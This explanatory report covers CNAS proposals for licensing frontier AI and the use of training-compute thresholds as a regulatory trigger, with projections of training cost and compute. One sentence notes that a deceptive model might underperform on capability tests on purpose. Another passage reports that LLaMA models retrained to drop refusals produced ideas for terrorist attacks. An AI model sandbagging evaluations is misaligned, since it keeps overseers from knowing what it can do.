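# CNAS proposals for licensing frontier AI and for compute thresholds that account for efficiency gains

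## Background: CNAS, frontier models and the debate over regulating them

Between July 2023 and September 2024, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published a series of texts on how the US government could oversee the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Two of the texts call for licenses, which would require developers to get the government's permission. Much of the work addresses how a government can tell in advance which models to oversee. The researchers looked to the computing power used to train a model. A law can set a threshold and cover every model above it. But as chips get cheaper and training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer resources, so a fixed threshold covers different models over time.

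### The think tank and its AI project

Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in 2007 to work on national security and defense policy. It is a mid-sized organization. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists a staff of 45 to 50, seven research programs and a budget of $13.6 million for fiscal year 2023. Many of its people have held posts in the Pentagon, the State Department or the White House. Paul Scharre, who wrote two of the texts, is its executive vice president. Scharre served as an Army Ranger and later worked on policy for autonomous weapons in the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

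CNAS takes no institutional positions, and each of its publications represents only its authors' views. CNAS itself therefore has no plan for licensing AI. Its researchers have written several texts, one with an outside colleague, and their recommendations differ.

The CNAS proposals came out of its AI Safety and Stability project, which CNAS (2022) announced in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT. The announcement dealt mostly with military matters, such as AI systems that fail in unexpected ways and rival states that rush them into service. Part of the project was "compute governance", which means controlling computing hardware to influence how AI develops.

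Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that counted advanced AI among the serious risks it wanted to reduce, funded the work. It lists a grant to CNAS of $5,149,398 over three years for work on AI policy, a figure it updated in April 2024. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, the longest of the texts, Scharre (2024) thanks Open Philanthropy for making the report possible. Readers may fairly keep the funder's outlook in mind, though CNAS's policy is to keep full control over the content of the work donors fund, and the report's numbers rest on published data that others can check. Open Philanthropy has since become Coefficient Giving (2025), and the CNAS project is now called *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, with "security" replacing "safety".

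### Training, chips and FLOP

A large AI model is a neural network with a huge number of parameters, which are numbers that together determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Before training, the parameters are close to random and the output is gibberish. Training finds better values for the parameters.

To train a language model, a program gives it a stretch of text and has it predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The program compares the prediction with the actual next token, works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model picks up a good deal of grammar, chemistry and the rules of coding languages without anyone programming them in, because they help with prediction. Developers usually follow this long phase with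 a shorter one, called fine-tuning, to make the model follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests.

Nearly all of this work is arithmetic, mostly multiplying and adding. Developers run it on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which perform a great many of these operations at once. A leading model needs tens of thousands of these chips, wired together in a data center and running for months.

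The unit for counting the arithmetic is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication, say, of two numbers stored in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of such operations that go into training a model. It is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which engineers give in FLOP per second. The two are related much as distance is to speed. Scharre names four things that determine the total, and they multiply:

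training compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed in actual use × training time

A developer who wants more training compute can therefore buy more chips, buy faster ones, use them more efficiently or wait longer.

### GPT-4 as the reference point

The CNAS projections start from GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022 and released in March 2023. OpenAI did not publish the training compute or an itemized cost, so the standard figures are outside estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models. Epoch put GPT-4's training compute at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the cost of the final training run at $50 million.

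According to leaked details that Scharre cites, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 GPUs. If each GPU sustained 10^14 operations per second, a round number chosen for convenience, the cluster would perform 2.5 × 10^18 operations per second and would need about 97 days to reach 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

Neither estimate is precise. Epoch's 90 percent confidence intervals are 1.1 to 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP for the compute and $30 million to $90 million for the cost. Epoch still lists the compute figure but labels it "low-precision". It has revised its estimates for other models. Scharre cited an Epoch figure of 8 × 10^25 FLOP for Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, but Epoch's later list gives 5 × 10^25.

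Cost figures also depend on what they include. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had spent $100 million to train GPT-4, a sum that may include earlier experiments. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts the cost at $40 million, counting energy and the share of the hardware's purchase price that the final run used up. That is close to Epoch's figure of $50 million, which was calculated differently.

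The same caution applies to compute, because by convention the term covers only the final training run and leaves out earlier trial runs, which can use a lot of compute. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included.

GPT-4 also took about ten times as much compute to train as the trend for large models at the time would have suggested. More than a year passed between the end of its training and the announcement of Gemini Ultra, the next publicly known model on that scale. Projections that start from GPT-4 therefore describe the single most expensive model of a given year, and a typical large model falls well below them. Epoch estimates that Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in early 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, about 22 times as much as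 GPT-4.

### The debate of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It had a million users within days and 100 million within months, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024). GPT-4 followed in the spring. Governments that had treated AI as a matter for specialists now had to decide whether and how to regulate it. Some of the field's best-known researchers, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warned that systems only somewhat more advanced could help people carry out cyber, chemical or biological attacks. Other experts doubted that this would happen soon, or at all.

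The evidence at the time consisted mostly of demonstrations. Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) collected several in *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”*. In one, researchers reversed the goal of a drug-discovery program so that it searched for molecules that damage the nervous system, and it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons. In another, a team connected GPT-4 to the internet and a remotely controlled laboratory, and found that it was sometimes willing to plan and carry out the synthesis of illegal drugs and chemical weapons. Programmers had also built a keystroke logger that used ChatGPT to generate new code each time it ran, which made it harder for security software to recognize.

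These cases show that the worry had some basis, but not that the models of 2023 were a grave danger. The drug-discovery program was a narrow tool that had little in common with GPT-4, and the keystroke logger was a new version of an old kind of malware.

The fullest early case for regulation made the same concession. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, which CNAS posted on its website on July 6, 2023, wrote that the models then in use did not yet seem capable of severe harm to public safety. Their concern was the next generation. They gave three reasons why it would be hard to regulate:

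- Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, and developers may fail to notice them.
- Once a model is in wide use, it is difficult to prevent people from misusing it.
- Models spread quickly, by theft, by imitation or because developers give them away.

The proposed remedy had three parts: safety standards, a duty to keep regulators informed, and some means of enforcement, such as licensing.

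The paper had 24 authors. Two of them listed CNAS as an affiliation: Tim Fist and Markus Anderljung, whose first affiliation was the Centre for the Governance of AI. Others worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that would be subject to such rules. According to a note on the first page, authorship did not imply that the individuals or their employers agreed with every claim. The paper is therefore good evidence of the ideas circulating that summer, but weaker evidence of what any one organization wanted.

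Opposition formed just as fast. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who thought that licensing could stifle innovation and that enforcing it would take "Orwellian" surveillance. The dispute rested on a more basic disagreement about whether the law should regulate AI models themselves or only what people do with them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) still placed that disagreement at the center of the field two years later. The CNAS texts are mainly about regulating models and the hardware behind them.

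### What "frontier" and "open-weight" mean

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" excludes specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, though advanced systems of that kind could also carry risks.

Toner and Fist distinguish two meanings of "frontier" in use in 2023. The first covers models at the cutting edge, so a model drops out when better ones overtake it. The second covers models that are dangerous beyond some level, however old they are. Anderljung and colleagues used the second meaning and admitted that their definition was too vague to write into law. Fist and colleagues combined the two, defining frontier models as those that are both at the cutting edge and powerful enough to have a real chance of causing severe harm. Toner and Fist thought the first meaning more workable.

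The choice of definition affects which models a rule has to cover. GPT-4 has long since left the frontier in the first sense, and whether it was ever there in the second depends on how much harm one thinks it can do. A rule meant to follow the cutting edge has to raise its threshold as models grow, while one meant to catch a fixed level of danger has to cover models that take less and less compute to build.

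An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 2, is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A developer can instead keep a model on its own servers and let customers use it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. The developer can then watch for misuse and cut people off, but it cannot do either once people have downloaded an open-weight model, and it cannot recall their copies.

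Most texts from 2023 and 2024 use "open-source" for such models. This use of the term is loose, since programmers normally reserve it for software with no restrictions on its use. Anderljung and colleagues say they mean any model freely available online, even if its license forbids certain uses.

### The four texts

In 2023 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) invited comments on national priorities for AI. Timothy Fist, Michael Depp and Caleb Withers of CNAS submitted a response on July 20, the earliest of the four main texts. They called for adjustable technical thresholds, checks on the customers of large data centers, and a new federal regulator with the power to license frontier AI.

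That summer CNAS also held a series of workshops with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. The participants included supporters and skeptics of regulation, and staff from Microsoft and OpenAI contributed technical advice. Helen Toner of CSET, then also a board member of OpenAI's nonprofit, wrote up the lessons with Fist in *Regulating the AI Frontier*, published on October 26, 2023. Toner and Fist, speaking only for themselves, concluded that the government could soon require developers to share information about their models, but that stricter requirements, such as licensing, were not yet ready to become law. Four days later President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

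Scharre's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, published in March 2024, is the most quantitative of the four. It projects how training compute, its cost and the efficiency of algorithms might grow into the 2030s and beyond. It also sets out what a government could do with the 10^26 threshold as these change, but does not choose among the options.

The last text, *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (Scharre, 2024), is an opinion essay for TIME magazine dated September 14, 2024. Scharre would regulate advanced chips on the model of nuclear materials. Only authorized computing providers could acquire the chips in large numbers, and only licensed companies could use them to train the most capable models.

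## Training compute as the trigger for regulation

In July 2023, Fist and colleagues wrote that no method could reliably predict, from a planned model's design and data, whether it would have a given dangerous ability. They therefore chose training compute as the trigger for regulation, since it was at least a "decent proxy" for what a model can do.

Their argument, which Toner and Fist developed that October after the CSET workshops, combines four claims. Models that take more compute to train tend to be more capable. A developer knows before training starts how much compute it will use. That compute costs so much that few companies can afford it. Training also requires large numbers of chips in data centers, which a government can monitor. Critics have attacked all four claims, and evidence since 2024 has most weakened the one about capability.

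### More compute and more capability

The link between compute and capability starts from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. These formulas relate training compute to a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Loss falls smoothly as developers add compute, parameters and data, so they can forecast it fairly well for a model larger than any they have trained.

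A model's capabilities improve less smoothly with training compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, gives arithmetic as an example. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when the scores jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring, because a test that gives no credit for a nearly right answer will show a sudden jump even if the underlying skill grew steadily. For many purposes, though, only the right answer is useful, so the jump still matters to people using the model.

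*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the fullest defense of compute thresholds, concludes that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is tight. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least for a while. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps defenders as much as attackers, and how well institutions cope with an attack.

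Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, drew a harsher conclusion from much the same facts. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that thresholds as governments had set them were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and in Hooker's view policymakers overrate their ability to predict which abilities will appear at which scale. No model in use at the time met the 10^26 criterion in Biden's executive order. Hooker took this as a sign that the rule was about conjectured future dangers and did little to audit the systems people were already using. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on the essay, adds that thresholds could pull safety staff away from near-term risks. (Cohere builds language models itself,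 so it had a stake in the matter.)

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands the purpose of thresholds. The American and European rules mostly use them to decide which models to examine more closely, and a crude proxy is good enough for that. This answers the complaint that compute is a poor measure of danger, but it is less of an answer to the worry that dangerous models may fall below the threshold and go unexamined. That worry seemed remote in the GPT-4 period, when Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* could still point out that the leading language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute.

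### What a developer knows in advance

A common rule of thumb for the training compute of a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the threshold of 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act and below the American threshold of 10^26. A developer sets the parameter and token counts before training begins because it has to secure chips and funding. It can therefore know in advance that it will cross a threshold, and tighten its security before there is a model to steal.

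Capability tests require a trained model. Heim and Koessler also describe problems with the tests themselves. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the result. Testers can show that a model is able to do something, but can hardly prove that it is not. A company can choose tests it expects its model to do well on, or have the model do badly on purpose, and a deceptive model might do badly on purpose without being asked. Training compute is harder to fake than test results and easier for an outsider to check.

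There is, however, no agreed standard for which compute to count. The usual convention counts only the final run of pre-training, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. The EU's AI Act counts the compute used for everything a developer does to raise a model's capabilities before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler favor counting only pre-training. They argue that scaling laws describe that phase and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent to the total. The highest figure they knew of was 14 percent, excluding one small robotics model. They also thought small measurement errors would hardly matter, because training compute was growing fourfold a year.

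Counting only pre-training compute was reasonable in 2024. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, a later phase in which a model attempts problems and a program adjusts it to make good answers more likely. As developers use more compute in this phase, a count of pre-training alone misses more of the total.

### The cost of crossing the line

In a footnote, Fist and colleagues suggested a threshold of about 10^27 "bit operations" for the next generation of models. The unit comes from US export controls, which multiply each operation by the length in bits of the numbers it uses. With 16-bit numbers, the threshold is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the compute used to train GPT-4. They expected it to cover only the handful of developers with around $100 million to spend on a model.

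Heim and Koessler estimated that a 10^26 run costs about $70 million and a 10^25 run about $7 million. They assumed a low rental rate for chips and left out staff and earlier experiments, so the actual costs would be higher. Even at the estimated prices, a university laboratory or a small startup falls outside the rule without having to apply for an exemption, which appealed to Toner and Fist for competition reasons.

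A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and more than 200 had done so by the time of writing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will have passed 10^26, with the yearly increase itself growing. The number of regulated developers would be lower, since a large company may train several models a year, but a regulator would still have to read all the paperwork. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar objected in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that compute thresholds could both burden open-source projects and miss high-performing models.

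Lawmakers can address the complaint about burdens by raising the compute threshold or adding a condition. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the compute also cost more than $100 million. Omaar's point about missed models is harder to address this way, because a higher threshold misses more of them.

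### Chips, data centers and evasion

Chips are physical objects, unlike algorithms and data, which are easy to copy and hard to trace. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make chips a convenient target for regulation: governments can detect large concentrations of them, deny people access to them, and count them, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones.

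A threshold in FLOP also determines how large a data center a developer needs to reach it in a given time. Performing 10^26 operations in 100 days requires a cluster that sustains about 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second. At 10^14 operations per second per chip, the round number used above for GPT-4, the cluster needs about 116,000 chips. Fist and colleagues wanted the government to identify the data centers that could reach the threshold within a given time or budget. Companies that rent out chips already bill by the hour, so they can estimate a customer's total compute without seeing the model or the training data.

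Toner and Fist warned that if large clusters of leading chips attracted onerous requirements, developers might learn to train on scattered or less advanced chips, which are much harder to track. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* notes that proposals for customer checks also use compute thresholds, to spare ordinary customers. If a developer can spread a training run across many providers, its use of each one may fall below the threshold. Data centers can also move to countries with looser rules. Toner and Fist proposed keeping providers' duties light enough that avoiding them would not be worth the effort.

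Toner and Fist were just as worried about creative accounting. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so many people and businesses split large sums into smaller ones. The two expected developers to find similar ways to keep their compute count under a threshold if stringent duties depended on it.

Heim and Koessler consider compute fairly robust to evasion, because a developer who uses less of it gets a weaker model. But a developer could stay below the threshold without using less in total by splitting up its compute use, much as a bank customer can split a large deposit to avoid a report. Congress made it a crime to split transactions for that purpose. For compute, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* mentions proposals to also monitor use below the threshold, where signs of splitting would show up.

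### Compute as an initial filter

Because training compute is a crude proxy, Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold only as an "initial filter". A developer whose model exceeds it would have to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks, and the test results would determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. A few precautions, such as strong security, could apply from the start, provided the developer may drop them if the model proves harmless. Their general rule is that crude measures should trigger only light, reversible duties, with burdensome ones reserved for more precise measures.

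Other regulations use thresholds in a similar way. The US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a full risk assessment of a contaminant only if its concentration exceeds a set level. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, though a platform of that size may well be harmless. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses "systemic risk", but the developer can try to show otherwise. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) put compute at one end of a scale and direct estimates of risk at the other. They consider risk estimates the ideal basis for decisions but still too unreliable, so for now they recommend that companies rely mainly on tested capabilities.

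The licensing plan of Fist and colleagues only partly fits this scheme. It uses compute as a filter to decide which developers must apply for a license, which they would get only if they met safety standards. But waiting for permission is a much heavier burden than filing a report, and Heim and Koessler hold that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold.

It is also worse for the filter to miss a dangerous model, which might then never be tested, than to flag a harmless one, whose developer would only do some unnecessary testing.

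### Five hard cases

Narrow biology models, such as those that predict protein structure, take little compute to train. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialized biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations misses practically all of them. Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequences, about one two-hundredth of GPT-4's compute. By July 2024, researchers estimated that one model had crossed it. A threshold this low could cover many more laboratories, and there is much less evidence that risk rises with compute for biological models, since data quality matters more. It is also hard to verify how much of a model's training data was biological, and a developer could add enough ordinary text to make it doubtful that the model was trained "primarily"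 on biological sequences.

Distillation poses a different problem. A developer has a large "teacher" model produce text and trains a small "student" on it, which can end up nearly as capable. By the usual convention, only the student's own training counts. The EU's wording also counts the compute used to generate the artificial data, but that may not be enough to reach the EU threshold. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters generates 2 trillion tokens for a student with 30 billion. Training the student takes about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so generating the text adds 1.6 × 10^24. The total is about 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the EU threshold. The student would cross it only if the law also counted the teacher's own training. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, points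 out that the EU could still classify the student as high-impact based on benchmarks and other indicators.

Reasoning models make it harder to decide which compute a threshold should count. They write out many intermediate steps before answering, and often do better the longer they work. Developers call the compute used to run a model inference compute, which is separate from training compute. The EU's cumulative wording includes the reinforcement learning that taught the model to reason, but excludes the compute it later uses on a customer's problem because the wording stops at deployment. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below the threshold could use more inference compute to match models above it, which "threatens to break this entire approach".

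According to the same paper, a model of GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times the inference compute, though the paper also shows a case in which performance kept rising through a 10,000-fold increase. The user also has to pay for the extra compute every time. A threshold that included inference would be difficult to write into a rule because it would depend on what each user did with the model. The paper suggests that a second, lower threshold for training compute might keep part of the approach workable.

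The training compute of a fine-tuned copy could plausibly include only the fine-tuning, or the fine-tuning plus all the compute used to train the original. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Under a cumulative rule, any copy of a model above the threshold is also above it. California's bill would have treated a copy as a new model only if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and otherwise as a derivative of the original.

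Either way, the threshold misses copies of models that fall just below it. Heim and Koessler cite research in which fine-tuning and other changes after pre-training improved models as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could thus come to perform like one trained with 10^26 or more, while its measured training compute barely rose. They suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower as a buffer, though they did not expect such improvements to let a model skip several generations. A copy can also become more dangerous without becoming more capable. Fist and colleagues describe how users retrained Meta's LLaMA models on conversations that contained no refusals. Such retraining can cost as little as a few hundred dollars. When tested, the retrained models produced ideas for terrorist attacks.

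The last case is a training run split in two, where coverage depends on the rule's wording. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, saves it, and has a subsidiary continue training it with another 6 × 10^25 at a different data center. Biden's order applied to "any model" trained with more than 10^26, so it would count both halves and cover the model. Fist and colleagues would have required a license for developers planning to exceed a set amount "during a training run". Read literally, that would treat the halves as two runs, each below 10^26. Even under the order's broader wording, each data center's records would show a customer under the limit, so someone would have to compare them. If the developer instead trains two separate models with 6 × 10^25 each, neither is covered. That seems right as long as each is weaker than a single large model would have been, but the developer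 could sell them as one product that sends every question to whichever model handles it better.

### How well compute predicts capability now

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that pre-training might soon stop producing most of the progress in AI, which would make distillation, long reasoning and fine-tuning more than minor gaps in a compute threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large pre-training runs, and good training text was getting scarce, while reasoning models kept setting new records. Caputo reasoned that if pre-training had a ceiling, more companies would reach it, and any differences above it would come from sources that a compute threshold does not measure. Caputo added that pre-training might recover, or that companies might find other ways of turning compute into progress.

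Later measurements support much of this. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, but several things changed within a few months, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found one exception, a coding test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Progress on it did not speed up, possibly because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks of that kind.

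Anthropic published some of the most direct evidence in December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that the loss from pre-training does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. The figures, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports them, show how much this matters:

| Model | Loss after pre-training | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
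|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores well below the reasoning models o1 and o3. The link from loss to capability in Heim and Koessler's chain is therefore no longer reliable. A rule that counted only pre-training would rank these models inaccurately by capability.

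Compute still matters, however. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares models from large and small developers. Models at the 95th percentile of training compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. With differences that large, compute separates the leading developers from most of the field fairly well, but it is a poor guide for comparing the leaders with one another. Among models from the ten main developers, those at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, even after the paper accounts for who built each model and when. That difference is larger than the tenfold gap between the EU and American thresholds.

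Broad trends also still link AI progress to scale. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that training compute and the length of the tasks AI can complete both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since any two things that grow steadily over the same years will be correlated. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which it was still updating in November 2026, describes AI progress as "dominated by scale".

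A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover Grok-3 but miss newer Claude models that are far more capable, partly because the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning, so counting cumulative compute would not bring those models over the threshold. A reply to the post quotes Anthropic as saying that they include models that "pushed the frontier of capabilities", and adds that the largest models may still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Grok-3 is well above the threshold, but a comment under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per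 Year* names it as a model whose developer used more compute to make up for inefficient methods.

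## The projected cost and compute of future training runs

How long a compute threshold stays useful depends partly on how fast training runs grow. In March 2024 Scharre projected that growth with a method simple enough to redo on a pocket calculator: start from GPT-4, then let compute and cost keep rising at the rates of recent years. On this basis, developers could train a model with about 1,000 times GPT-4's compute by the late 2020s or early 2030s. They would need no government money and no breakthrough in chip design. (Counting better algorithms as well, Scharre put the gain at about a million times.)

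Scharre describes these figures as projections, not predictions. They show where the trends would lead if they continued, though some scenarios assume that a trend slows. It is easy to mistake the projections for predictions because Scharre also tells policymakers to prepare for "vastly more powerful" systems as the baseline.

### Two growth rates and a starting point

Scharre's projection starts in 2022 with GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that the model's final training run used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $50 million. To project forward from these figures, Scharre needed growth rates for compute and cost.

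Epoch AI fitted a trend to 47 large models from 2015 to 2023 and found that their training compute doubled every 7.0 months. Training compute for leading models of all sizes had doubled slightly faster, every 6.3 months since 2010, but Scharre used the slower rate because he was estimating the cost of the largest models.

Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues studied 47 AI chips from 2010 to 2023 and estimated that price-performance, the computing speed a dollar buys, doubles every 2.1 years. This is an average for the market. A developer that cannot buy the newest chips, for instance because of US export controls, pays more for the same compute.

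Developers rarely publish what they spend, so nobody had measured the growth in cost directly. Scharre calculated it from the other two rates. A developer can get more compute by spending more or by getting more for each dollar, and the two effects multiply:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

When growth factors multiply, their doublings add up. Each month, compute goes through 1/7.0 of a doubling. Better chips supply 1/25.2 of a doubling, and higher spending has to supply the rest:

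1/7.0 − 1/25.2 = 0.1429 − 0.0397 = 0.1032 ≈ 1/9.7

The cost of the largest training run therefore doubles every 9.7 months. Each year, compute grows 3.3-fold, price-performance 1.4-fold and cost 2.4-fold. Nearly three quarters of the doublings in compute come from higher spending, so the projection depends much more on companies' willingness to pay than on progress in chips.

The accuracy of the subtraction depends on the two rates it uses. Scharre took the method from Ben Cottier, who had used it a year earlier with older estimates and found that costs doubled about every 18 months, almost twice as long as in Scharre's projection. The method also uses the price-performance of chips as they come to market, while developers often train on chips they bought earlier. Cottier tried a second version that used the chips each model was actually trained on.

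### Working out 2027

With a doubling time of 7.0 months, compute doubles 60/7.0 = 8.57 times in the 60 months between 2022 and 2027. That is a factor of 2^8.57, or about 380, which takes GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to 8.0 × 10^27. Cost, with a doubling time of 9.7 months, doubles 60/9.7 = 6.19 times, a factor of about 73, and rises from $50 million to $3.6 billion. The two results are consistent because chips give 5.2 times as much compute per dollar over the same period, so 73 times the money buys about 380 times the compute.

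The same calculation works for any date, as long as it starts from late 2022. The threshold of 10^26 FLOP in Biden's executive order is 4.8 times GPT-4's compute, or 2.25 doublings, which take 16 months. Scharre therefore projects the first training run of that size in early 2024, at a cost of about $155 million.

A 1,000-fold increase over GPT-4's training compute takes ten doublings, or 70 months, which puts it in 2028. Scharre rounds the cost to $10 billion. The CNAS report also gives this milestone as 10^28 FLOP, although 1,000 times GPT-4's compute is 2.1 × 10^28 FLOP. The difference is about one doubling, or seven months.

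### The assumed limit on private spending

If costs grew at a constant rate, a single training run would cost $50 billion in 2030, $600 billion in 2033 and $8 trillion in 2036. The 2036 figure is about a third of the US economy, which Scharre puts at $23 trillion, so growth has to slow at some point.

Scharre assumed that a large company could spend tens of billions of dollars a year on training if it expected a big enough payoff, and used $20 billion as the limit when calculating dates. The evidence for this is what companies were already spending on other things. In 2022, the chipmaker TSMC made capital investments of $36 billion, Meta $32 billion and Amazon $59 billion, though Amazon's figure includes warehouses and transport. Meta had also spent $36 billion over four years on its virtual-reality "metaverse", with no guarantee of a return.

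Scharre thought that only governments had historically been able to pay more than that. The Manhattan Project cost more than $30 billion in 2022 dollars, and the Apollo program cost about $25 billion a year at its peak. Scharre set no upper limit for governments, which could spend much more in an emergency.

If growth stays constant, a training run would cost $20 billion in 2029 and use about 4,000 times as much compute as GPT-4. An increase of 1,000 times is therefore well within the limit, and would still be within it if the true limit were half as high.

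Training costs and capital spending are not directly comparable, however, because the cost of a run covers only the time it uses the chips, while capital spending pays for the chips outright. If chips last four years and a run takes 100 days, someone must buy about $15 worth of hardware for every dollar the run costs. A $20 billion run would therefore need facilities worth roughly $290 billion. The chips can do other work for the rest of those four years, and a developer can rent them instead of buying, but someone still has to pay for them up front. Under the same assumptions, a company that invested $30 billion in 2023, all of it in AI hardware, could have supported a run costing about $2 billion.

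### Three scenarios

A company that is approaching the limit of its budget would probably slow down before reaching it. In the second scenario, Scharre therefore lets the doubling time for cost lengthen by 1.5 months every year, a figure the report openly calls arbitrary. After *t* years the doubling time is 9.7 + 1.5*t* months, and the number of doublings so far is

8 × ln(1 + 0.155*t*)

The projected cost of a training run doubles 4.6 times in five years, growing by a factor of 24 to $1.2 billion. If chips keep improving at their previous rate, each dollar will also buy 5.2 times as much compute, so a training run in 2027 would use about 125 times as much compute as GPT-4's.

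The third scenario, also illustrative, adds a limit on hardware improvement. Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu had estimated that GPUs would stop improving between 2027 and 2035, as transistors approach the size of a single silicon atom. Scharre assumes that improvement slows from 2027 and ends by 2035, which is about equivalent to a sudden stop in 2031. Another estimate, based on the energy efficiency of chips, puts the physical limit in the mid-2040s.

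| Scenario | | 2024 | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | Cost | $280 million | $3.6 billion | $50 billion | $600 billion | $8 trillion |
| | FLOP | 2.3 × 10^26 | 8.0 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^29 | 1.0 × 10^31 | 3.5 × 10^32 |
| Slowing cost growth | Cost | $220 million | $1.2 billion | $4.3 billion | $12 billion | $30 billion |
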